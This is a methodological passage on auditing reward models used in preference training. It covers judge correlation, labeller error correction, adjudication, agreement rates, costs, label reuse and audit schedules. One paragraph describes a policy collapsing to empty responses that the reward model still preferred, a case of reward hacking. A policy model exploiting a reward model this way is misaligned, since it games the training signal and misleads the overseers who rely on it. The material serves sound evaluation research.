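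Adding judges helps less than it might seem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges, including on preference pairs. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items.

Choosing a judge from another family may not help much either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana had pairs of models judge whether statements were true, using simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that share rose slightly. A more accurate judge, such as a specialised one that looks up drug doses, is likely to help more.

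The team can test a candidate judge on confident errors people have already found, for example by playing *Beat the Machine*. If the judge catches 30 of 100, the team has good reason to doubt the 80% assumption. The test can still be misleading, because the errors people find may be easier or harder for the judge to catch than those still hidden in the region.

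## Telling model errors from labeller mistakes

Random samples and targeted searches both rely on people to decide whether the reward model was wrong, and people make mistakes too. A few wrong labels hardly matter in the boundary region, because the model makes so many errors there, but in the confident region labellers' mistakes can easily outnumber the model's.

Suppose labellers choose the wrong response on 5% of easy pairs, independently of the model's errors, and the team has them label 3,740 confident pairs, as under Neyman's rule. The model is wrong on 0.1% of these pairs, or 3.7, and labellers disagree with it on 95% of those, or 3.6. It is right on the other 3,736, and labellers wrongly disagree with it on 5% of those, or 187. Only about 4 of the roughly 190 disagreements are therefore model errors. If the team counted every disagreement as a model error, it would report an error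 rate of 5.1% instead of 0.1%.

| | Confident region, labellers 5% wrong | Boundary region, labellers 5% wrong | Boundary region, labellers 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs checked | 3,740 | 6,260 | 6,260 |
| Model wrong, labeller right | 3.6 | 2,081 | 1,753 |
| Model right, labeller wrong | 187 | 203 | 814 |
| Share of disagreements that are model errors | 2% | 91% | 68% |

Even if labellers were wrong on only 0.1% of easy pairs, as rarely as the model, half of the disagreements would be their mistakes.

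*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, using new human labels for its 50,000 validation images. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all images, but for 61% of those that all 66 classifiers got wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) found a similar effect in preference and multiple-choice benchmarks. Land and Bikel flagged items on which stronger models were less likely to give the official answer. GPT-5.4, weighing several models' judgements, classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. The benchmarks included RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, so some of the confident errors that Zhu and colleagues counted on those three may be mistakes in the benchmarks.

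Label noise matters less for a weaker model. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) tested a classifier that was wrong on 13% of 1,065 items. The two language models used as labellers disagreed on 3.5% of the items, and only 11% of the classifier's errors were on those items.

### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to measure how common a rare disease is. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978:

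true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. In the audit, the test is a labeller, and a positive result is a disagreement with the model. Both are 95% and the expected observed rate is 5.09%, so the formula gives 0.0009/0.9, or 0.1%.

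This is the right answer on average, but a single audit could be far off. The formula subtracts 5 percentage points of expected labeller mistakes from an observed 5.09, leaving only 0.09. Random variation in the number of disagreements gives the corrected rate a standard error of 0.40 points, four times the rate. The estimate would be negative in 39% of audits. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to correct a language model's classifications, sets such estimates to zero. A team that did the same would report a perfect reward model in about four audits out of ten. Getting within 0.1 points of the true rate, as the specification requires, would take about 230,000 labels.

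The correction assumes the team knows exactly how often labellers are wrong. If the team assumes 5%, the corrected error rate averages 0.65% when the real figure is 5.5% and −0.45% when it is 4.5%.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, use the example of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The Rogan-Gladen correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence*, reanalysed an early COVID-19 survey in California, in which 50 of 3,330 volunteers tested positive for antibodies. The test had given 3 false positives among 371 samples without antibodies, a rate that would produce about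 27 false positives in the survey. Three of the four methods they compared on these figures gave confidence intervals that included zero.

The correction also becomes unstable when the test is poor. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that its variance grows as 1/J², where J is the formula's denominator. In the running example J is 0.9, so the labellers are good enough, and the problem is that errors are so rare. Fiedler also warns that J can vary with what is being judged. The same language model judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's biology answers and 0.38 on another's. Labellers' error rates on ordinary pairs may also not hold for pairs the reward model is confident about.

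### Reviewing the disagreements

Instead of estimating how many of the 190 disagreements are labeller mistakes, the team can look at each one again. This further review is called adjudication, and it covers only about 10% of the sample:

1. The team escalates every disagreement and mixes in an equal number of randomly chosen agreements.
2. Two reviewers judge each pair separately. They see neither the model's scores nor the first label, and the responses appear in random order.
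3. If the reviewers differ, a third decides.
4. If anyone suspects a safety failure, the pair goes to a specialist, whatever the other votes.

The number of reviewers matters because there are so many labeller mistakes to clear away. If each reviewer is also wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the 190 disagreements turn out as follows:

| Reviewers who must side with the first labeller | Model errors confirmed | Labeller mistakes wrongly confirmed |
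|---|---|---|
| One of one | 3.4 | 9.3 |
| Two of two | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Two of three | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Three of three | 3.0 | 0.02 |

With a single reviewer, most of the "confirmed" model errors would still be labeller mistakes. Using two reviewers and adding a third only when they disagree gives the same result as a majority vote of three, and takes about 400 reviews for the disagreements. The few pairs left at the end can then be discussed at length. However, if a pair is confusing in a way that misleads everyone, extra reviewers will repeat the mistake.

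Reviewers should not see earlier verdicts, because people readily justify a choice they did not make. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared AI responses and explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and one praised the accuracy of an answer they had rejected. Wu did not test whether a model's verdict sways reviewers, but hiding it takes almost no effort.

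### Errors that the first labeller misses

If the team reviews only disagreements, adjudication can remove errors from the count but never add any. The US FDA warns against this in its guidance on diagnostic studies. In its worked example, a new test and an older, imperfect one disagree on 9 of 220 patients. The new test is wrong about 8 patients, but only one of them is among those 9. For the other 7, both tests give the same wrong result. The FDA says researchers must also check some of the cases where the tests agree, as Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) had recommended.

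Checking a few pairs where the model and labeller agree would rarely reveal an error in the confident region. Even if labellers missed half of the model's errors, a random sample of 190 such pairs would have only a 10% chance of including one. The main reason to include these pairs is to stop reviewers from assuming that every pair they see is in dispute.

To measure how many errors labellers miss, the team can mix pairs that the model is known to get wrong into the first labellers' ordinary work and count how many they catch. These pairs can come from earlier audits or searches, or a pharmacist can create them by changing the dose in a sound answer. The team leaves them out of its error estimate. It should also send them through adjudication, because reviewers can wrongly dismiss an error that the first labeller caught.

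A sample with no detected errors is weaker evidence if people miss some errors. If they catch a share s of critical errors and find none in the sample, the upper limit on the critical error rate is 1/s times as high as it would be if they caught every one. That is why the earlier calculation required 37,400 clean labels at a share of 80%. But if the 80% comes from catching 80 of 100 seeded errors, the true share could be as low as 71%. Allowing for that while keeping the total risk at 5% raises the requirement to about 52,100 clean labels.

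Seeded errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones. If labellers catch most of the seeded errors but only 20% of the real ones, 29,956 clean labels can rule out 450 critical errors (a rate of 0.05%), but not 90. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge that detected about a fifth of the kinds of defect in AI agents that handle transactions. It flagged nothing on one dataset, so the Rogan–Gladen formula could not recover the true rate.

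The limit on critical errors needs planted pairs that the model got wrong, but estimating the average error rate needs a different mix. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends choosing the mix of known-answer items that makes the corrected estimate most precise. When only 0.1% of predictions are wrong, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from specificity, so most of these items should be pairs that the model got right.

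### How often people agree

People agree more when one response is clearly better, but the measured rates vary widely:

| Comparison | Slight preference | Strong preference | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, three days later | 58.6% | 73.9% | 68.0% |
| One labeller and the others, where the others all agree | 96.4% | 100% | 98.4% |

The first row comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which ten people repeated 75 judgements of answers to their own ChatGPT queries. The second comes from *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026), which used about 7,200 votes in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. The 100% is less impressive than it looks because it leaves out votes where the other labellers disagreed among themselves, and the dataset's creators had already removed pairs with high disagreement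 (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025).

Such filtering can raise measured agreement considerably. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the dataset's predecessor, kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality checks and filtering. An audit can't discard the pairs that people disagree about, so its labels will look more like the unfiltered ones. In *SocialArena* (2026), three labellers chose among four options for each item. All three agreed on 39.2% of items, only two agreed on 52.5%, and all three differed on 8.3%.

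High agreement can also be uninformative. Two annotators in *PairPref* (2026) checked whether 200 pairs met a requirement. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time, yet kappa was 0. A labeller who always sided with the reward model would agree with the correct answer on 99.9% of confident pairs and catch none of its errors.

### Slips, tastes and broken rules

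A reward model can be confident about pairs that people disagree on. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models favoured one response about as strongly when labellers were divided as when they agreed. Labellers disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. In the disagreements the researchers sampled, 38% and 44% involved differences over length, while only 14% and 24% involved errors in a response; some disagreements could have more than one cause. Many disagreements on pairs where the model is confident could therefore be differences in taste.

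The team needs to separate three kinds of disagreement:

| Kind | Example | Does it count as a model error? |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The labeller reads 5 mg as 50 mg | No. It counts towards the labeller's error rate |
| Difference in taste | The labeller prefers the shorter of two sound answers | Only if the team has adopted majority preference as its standard and a clear majority prefers the other response |
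| Breach of a written safety rule | The model prefers a dose above the stated maximum to a safe one | Yes, however many people prefer the response |

Written instructions make it easier to tell model errors from labeller mistakes. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), labellers followed guidelines that depended on the type of task and on how objective and controversial the preference was, and they had to use a search engine for factual claims. A labeller who looks up a drug's maximum dose is much less likely to be persuaded by a fluent wrong answer. In a later, fully automatic stage, though, the developers kept existing labels without rechecking them wherever the reward model was confident enough.

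People disagree about whether the majority's preference is the right standard for matters of taste. Developers commonly combine several people's labels by majority vote, which cancels out individual mistakes and gives the reward model one clear target. This is convenient when a single policy has to serve everyone. Zhang and colleagues object that a policy trained this way learns to serve one group of users even when others reasonably want something else. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a set of reward models instead, so that the share of models that prefer each response matches the share of people who do.

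The choice of standard changes what the audit counts as a model error. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A and the reward model gives A a 98% chance of winning. The model is right by the majority standard but badly overconfident by Halpern and colleagues' standard. The majority standard also requires more than three labels per comparison, because a panel of three would choose B 35% of the time.

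For critical errors, a written rule is easier to justify than either standard. A dangerous dose is still dangerous even if most people like how the answer reads, and Halpern and colleagues accept that a shared standard may be reasonable for safety. Rules still leave unclear cases, such as whether a warning makes a risky answer acceptable. The FDA suggests that researchers with unclear test results can report their figures twice, counting those results first as positive and then as negative. If the team confirms 4 errors among its 3,740 pairs and can't settle another 6, it would report an error rate of 0.11% to 0.27%.

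## What the audit costs and how to repeat it

The cost of auditing depends on how many pairs people check, how much expertise the checks need and how often the team repeats the audit. Repeat audits can be cheaper than the first because most human verdicts remain valid after the reward model changes.

### A cost formula

Suppose each audit uses n first-pass labels at a price of c₁, a adjudication reviews at c₂ and J second-judge calls at c₃. A series of R audits then costs

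R × (n·c₁ + a·c₂ + J·c₃).

The number of reviews, a, depends on d, the share of the n first-pass labels that disagree with the reward model. The team reviews every disagreement and an equal number of agreements. Each pair takes about 2.1 reviews, so a is about 4.2 × d × n. If labellers are wrong on 5% of pairs, this comes to 0.21 reviews per label.

Careless labelling adds work because every mistake leads to more reviews. In their work on the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, Liu and colleagues found that people working without language models matched only 81% of the verified labels on objective questions. If the audit's labellers were wrong on 19% of confident pairs, the team would need 0.8 reviews per label, nearly four times as many. This estimate is pessimistic because confident pairs are probably easier to label than those questions.

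### What a label costs

Liu and colleagues put the cost of an ordinary preference label at $0.10 to $0.70, with each label taking between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues estimate $1.30 to $1.55 for labour alone, dividing the crowdworker costs of a 2022 project by the number of samples it collected. Simpler labels can cost less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), workers earning £9 an hour classified single comments as hate speech or not, at about $0.08 per comment.

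Expert labels start at around $4 each. Licensed physicians received $4 per preference pair for *ProMedical* (2026), or about $8 an hour, since each pair took about 30 minutes. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues had 51 lawyers compare pieces of legal work. They valued the time of lawyers recruited through a data company at $125 an hour and that of lawyers at large law firms at $1,000 an hour. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, which comes to $4 at the lower rate and $32 at the higher one.

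Two minutes may be too short for a safety check. Yang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better work was associated with its greater length. A 30-minute check at $125 an hour would cost $62.50.

Published prices range from about $0.10 to $1.55 for an ordinary preference label and from $4 to $32 for an expert one. Slow expert checks cost more. Model verdicts are far cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues paid one to two cents per pair, which covered writing the conversation and 32 verdicts from an open-weight model. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 short comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each.

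### Pricing the audits

The table assumes $1 per first-pass label, $4 per review and $0.01 per second-judge call, with labellers and reviewers each wrong 5% of the time. The first three rows give the price of a sample large enough to rule out the stated rate with 95% confidence if it is clean. The last two rows show ways to meet the team's specification of at most 90 critical errors.

| Audit | First-pass labels | Share of a round's 10,000 labels | Cost | Chance that the running example passes |
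|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident errors below 1% | 299 | 3% | $550 | 74% |
| Confident errors below 0.1% | 2,995 | 30% | $5,550 | 5% |
| Critical errors below 0.005% | 59,914 | 599% | $111,000 | 5% |
| Critical errors at most 0.01%, random sample | 29,150 | 292% | $54,000 | 23% |
| Critical errors at most 0.01%, with a second judge | 46,560 | 466% | $106,000 | 74% |

The chances of passing are only 5% because the running example's true rates are exactly 0.1% and 0.005%, and an audit meant to rule out those rates should usually fail. A team that wants a good chance of passing needs either a safer reward model or a larger sample that allows for some errors.

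The second-judge design costs about twice as much as the random sample for the same limit, but it is far more likely to pass. Without a judge, an 80% chance of passing would take about 160,000 labels and cost nearly $300,000. The judge accounts for only $9,000 of the design's $106,000 cost, as long as it catches 80% of the errors.

A judge saves even more if the team only wants to find critical errors. Random sampling costs about $37,000 per critical error found. Labelling 10,000 flagged pairs costs about $33,000, including the judge, and finds 20 on average, or roughly $1,700 each. With the worst judge considered earlier, which catches only 4% of errors, each would cost about $28,000 to find.

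These totals depend heavily on the price of reviews. At $32 a review, the cost per first-pass label rises from $1.85 to $7.83, and the 0.005% audit costs about $470,000. In an audit of critical errors, the team can save money by skipping disagreements that are clearly about taste.

Time may be a tighter limit than money. Liu and colleagues had fewer than 20 annotators, who together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that pace, the 0.1% audit would take one to one and a half weeks. The 0.005% audit would take 20 to 30 weeks, and the team may have replaced the reward model by then.

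### What training loses

Labels used for the audit are not available for the boundary region. How much they would help there depends partly on how much active learning improves on random selection, and the evidence on this is mixed.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. Four language models with up to 7 billion parameters generated the responses, and reward models or GPT-5 models labelled them. The goals were harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, with 10,000 examples for each. Random and active selection had the same labelling budget, and each combination ran three times.

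The win rate is how often the trained policy's response beat the starting policy's. Across the 27 reported combinations of goal, model and labeller, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17, though many of the differences were small. When GPT-5 judged instruction-following, the win rate was 54.7% with random selection and 49.0% with active selection. When GPT-5-mini judged the harmlessness of one small model, the figures were 85.1% and 66.4%. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per cycle, 181 seconds against 9.

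Active selection did help when training was unstable. With two of the weaker labellers, Gemma-2B's average score on general ability tests fell by 10 to 12 percentage points under random selection but hardly changed under active selection.

Oh and colleagues tested one active rule, which chose prompts where the policy was uncertain and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. The running example's team chooses the pairs with the smallest predicted difference, so these results don't show that labels on close pairs are worthless.

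Melikidze and colleagues also favoured large gaps, but in their DPO experiments, policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 actively selected pairs clearly beat policies trained on 60,000 random ones. One likely reason is that Melikidze and colleagues used responses from 30 models of varying quality, so a selection rule could find pairs with a real gap. The responses in Oh and colleagues' tests all came from the policy being trained.

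The advantage was smaller for reward models. On RewardBench 2, random selection raised the score of Melikidze and colleagues' reward model from 0.290 to 0.568, and the best active rule raised it to 0.629. A rule that chose the most uncertain pairs reached 0.587, but its lead over random selection was within the margin they attribute to chance.

Other results favour active learning more strongly. Zhao and Jun used reward models to pick the best of eight responses. Two larger reward models rated the picks higher when the model had been trained on pairs chosen by Zhao and Jun's rule than when it had been trained on random pairs. Asghari and colleagues reported a tenfold saving that also came partly from active selection. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* reports no such gain on human labels, but those labels came from many annotators, and its main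 method was designed for one.

Even where random selection does as well as active selection, moving labels to the audit makes them less useful for training. These studies sampled at random from all the available pairs, but the audit samples only from pairs the model is confident about, and most labels on those pairs improve the model little. A cautious team would assume that audit labels contribute nothing to training.

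For a rough estimate, suppose unlimited labels would remove 10 of the 35 percentage points of error in the boundary region, and this removable error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. If the audit takes 3% of the labels in every round, the removable error rises from 10 points to 10.15, or about 150 more wrong pairs out of 100,000. If it takes 30%, the removable error rises to about 12 points, or about 1,950 more wrong pairs. The 0.005% audit would stop training on new human labels for six rounds.

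Real learning curves are less regular. Banerjee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on human judgements of summaries. Reducing the labels from 12,000 to 10,000 lowered its win rate by one percentage point, from 53% to 52%, but reducing them to 8,000 lowered it by another seven, to 45%.

The loss is small when the audit takes a few per cent of the labels or when the reward model has stopped improving much. It is larger when the team is starting on a specialist topic with few labels. Labels from a model could make up some of the loss. Banerjee and colleagues found that, on helpfulness, matching synthetic data with human labels took roughly 100 times the budget, although a language model judged the results. But Liu and colleagues could not get satisfactory reward models from automatic labelling alone.

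### Using old verdicts again

A human verdict records which of two fixed responses is better. Retraining changes the reward model's scores but not the responses, so the verdict still holds. After each refit, the team can reuse its old audit labels:

1. Score every audited pair with the new reward model.
2. Keep the pairs that fall in the new confident region.
3. Compare the new predictions with the stored verdicts.
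4. Weight each result by the inverse of the pair's recorded chance of selection.

Suppose the team labelled 2,000 random pairs from the original confident region of 900,000, so each label represents 450 pairs. After a refit, 880,000 of those pairs are still in the region and 40,000 former boundary pairs have joined them. About 1,956 of the old labels still apply. The new pairs have no random audit labels, because active learning chose any that people have already seen. Sampling them at the old rate would take 89 labels, but 400 would be safer, since the model was unsure of these pairs until recently. Each of the 400 labels would represent 100 pairs.

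The team can reuse labels to meet the specification over several rounds. If it adds 2,000 random labels per round and never trains on them, it has 30,000 after 15 rounds, slightly more than the 29,150 it needs. Both old and new labels count towards the test of the current model. As before, a sample of this size would probably include a critical error, unless the team had fixed some along the way.

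The second judge's verdicts can also be reused after retraining. The team pays $9,000 once, then compares the stored verdicts with each new model's predictions for almost nothing. Verdicts of either kind can still become outdated if the facts or the safety rules change, for example when regulators lower a drug's maximum dose.

### When old labels stop working

Once the reward model has trained on an audit label, that label can no longer be used to measure the model's error, because the model may learn the right answer for that pair and still be wrong on similar ones. Training on close copies of an audited pair causes the same problem, so pairs that share a prompt should all go in the training data or all go in the held-out sample. To guard against such leaks, Liu and colleagues deleted any training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a test prompt.

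Repairs can make a held-out sample misleading even if the model never trains on it. Suppose a reward model has 45 unrelated critical errors, and the sample contains one of them. The team fixes that error by collecting new training data on its topic. The old sample now looks clean, but the other 44 errors remain. Removing the pair, or the batch it came from, would not help, since the remaining sample would be clean only because the team had removed the error. The team should keep counting the repaired error until it has drawn a completely new sample.

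Reusing a sample also gives no new chance of finding problems it missed. If the first 2,000 labels include no pairs about the drug with a lower dose for children, rechecking them after every refit will never expose that problem.

Labels on the policy's outputs go out of date fastest because those outputs change during training. Oh and colleagues describe a run in which Gemma-2B's responses averaged 206 characters at the start and 59 after 200 training steps. After 500 steps, every sampled response was empty, yet the reward model preferred the trained policy's responses more than 70% of the time. None of the 16 responses sampled at the start was empty, so an audit of those responses would have missed the problem.

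The policy can change while people are labelling. Asghari and colleagues' system updates it after every 64 comparisons. A team using such a system has to save a copy of the policy and audit that copy.

### A schedule

In the running example, the team could divide each round's 10,000 labels like this:

| Part | Labels | Which pairs | What happens to the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 7,000 | Boundary pairs chosen by active learning | The reward model trains on them |
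| Held out | 2,000 | Random confident pairs from the pool, including newcomers | They measure this reward model and later ones, and no model trains on them |
| Released | 500 | Confident pairs that the second judge flags | They help find errors, then join the training data |
| Fresh | 500 | Confident cross-policy pairs from the current policy | They measure this policy only, and the team keeps any failures as examples |

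The audit takes 30% of the labels and costs about $5,900 a round, plus a one-time $9,000 for the judge. After two rounds, the held-out labels can be used to estimate the average error rate to within about 0.1 percentage points. If the judge is as good as assumed, the 500 released labels contain on average about 20 confident errors and one critical error. Labels that expose confident errors can be especially useful for training, so they recover some of the loss.

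After 15 rounds, the team could hold out fewer new labels each round and use the rest for training. It should still gradually replace the oldest held-out labels so that the sample continues to include new pairs.

Nobody should be able to predict which pairs the audit will select. If developers know in advance, they can improve the model on those pairs and leave the rest unchanged, perhaps without meaning to. The team can prevent this in four steps:

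1. Save the reward model, the policy, the threshold and the list of eligible pairs, and record a digital fingerprint of each.
2. Only then choose the random seed for the draw, for example by rolling dice in front of people from outside the team. Election officials in Colorado do this for their ballot audits.
3. Generate the policy's responses and draw the sample with that seed.
4. Mix the audit pairs into the labellers' ordinary work, without the model's scores.

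### Responding to what the audit finds

The team should decide on its responses before it sees any results, when there is less pressure to explain a bad one away.

An isolated ordinary error needs no special response. At an error rate of 0.1%, each round's 2,000 held-out labels should include about two errors. The team records them and watches for a pattern.

When the audit finds an isolated critical error, the team should search more widely. It has people label the 20 pairs in the confident region that are most similar to the error, then looks at other drugs, other age groups and reworded versions of the prompt. If two or more of the 20 pairs are wrong, the team treats the errors as a cluster. At the usual error rate of 0.1%, two or more would be wrong by chance in about one in 5,000 searches. The search would almost certainly detect a cluster in a group where 75% of pairs are wrong, but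 would detect one only 61% of the time where 10% are wrong.

Liu and colleagues used a similar search to build their training data, retrieving pairs that resembled the reward model's errors. When they used language models to label pairs, they also gave them similar, human-checked pairs as examples. This raised the models' agreement with verified labels from 87% to 93% on objective questions. The team could likewise give the second judge its confirmed errors as examples to help it search the rest of the pool.

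When errors form a cluster, the team repairs the whole group. People label every pair in it, and the system stops accepting predictions on that topic without a human label. The team also checks its existing training labels for the same mistake, since the model may have learned it from the labellers. After retraining, the team tests the repair on new pairs and on the current policy's answers to similar prompts.

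An average error rate above tolerance is a reason to lower the uncertainty threshold, so that the system accepts fewer predictions unchecked. Suppose the team tolerates 0.5% and finds 40 errors in 4,000 held-out labels, or 1%. It lowers the threshold until the remaining predictions meet the tolerance, then checks the new threshold on a fresh sample of labels, because it chose that threshold to fit the old ones. Pairs that no longer qualify stay out of training until people label them. A lower threshold removes few critical errors if the model assigns them especially low uncertainty.

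Training against the reward model should pause if the fresh draws include a safety failure where the reward model preferred the unsafe response, because further training could make such responses more common. If the policy's failure rate were the tolerated 0.01%, a sample of 500 would include a failure only 5% of the time, so one confirmed failure is fairly strong evidence that the rate is too high. A sample with no failures is much less informative because it shows only that the rate is probably below 0.6%.

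Over 15 rounds, a policy exactly at the tolerated rate would have a 53% chance of triggering at least one pause, so pauses need to be easy to recover from. The team can save the policy regularly and return to a copy from before the failure appeared, though this loses some progress. It then widens the search, retrains the reward model and draws another fresh sample. Training resumes once the reward model ranks the known failures correctly and the new sample contains no others.
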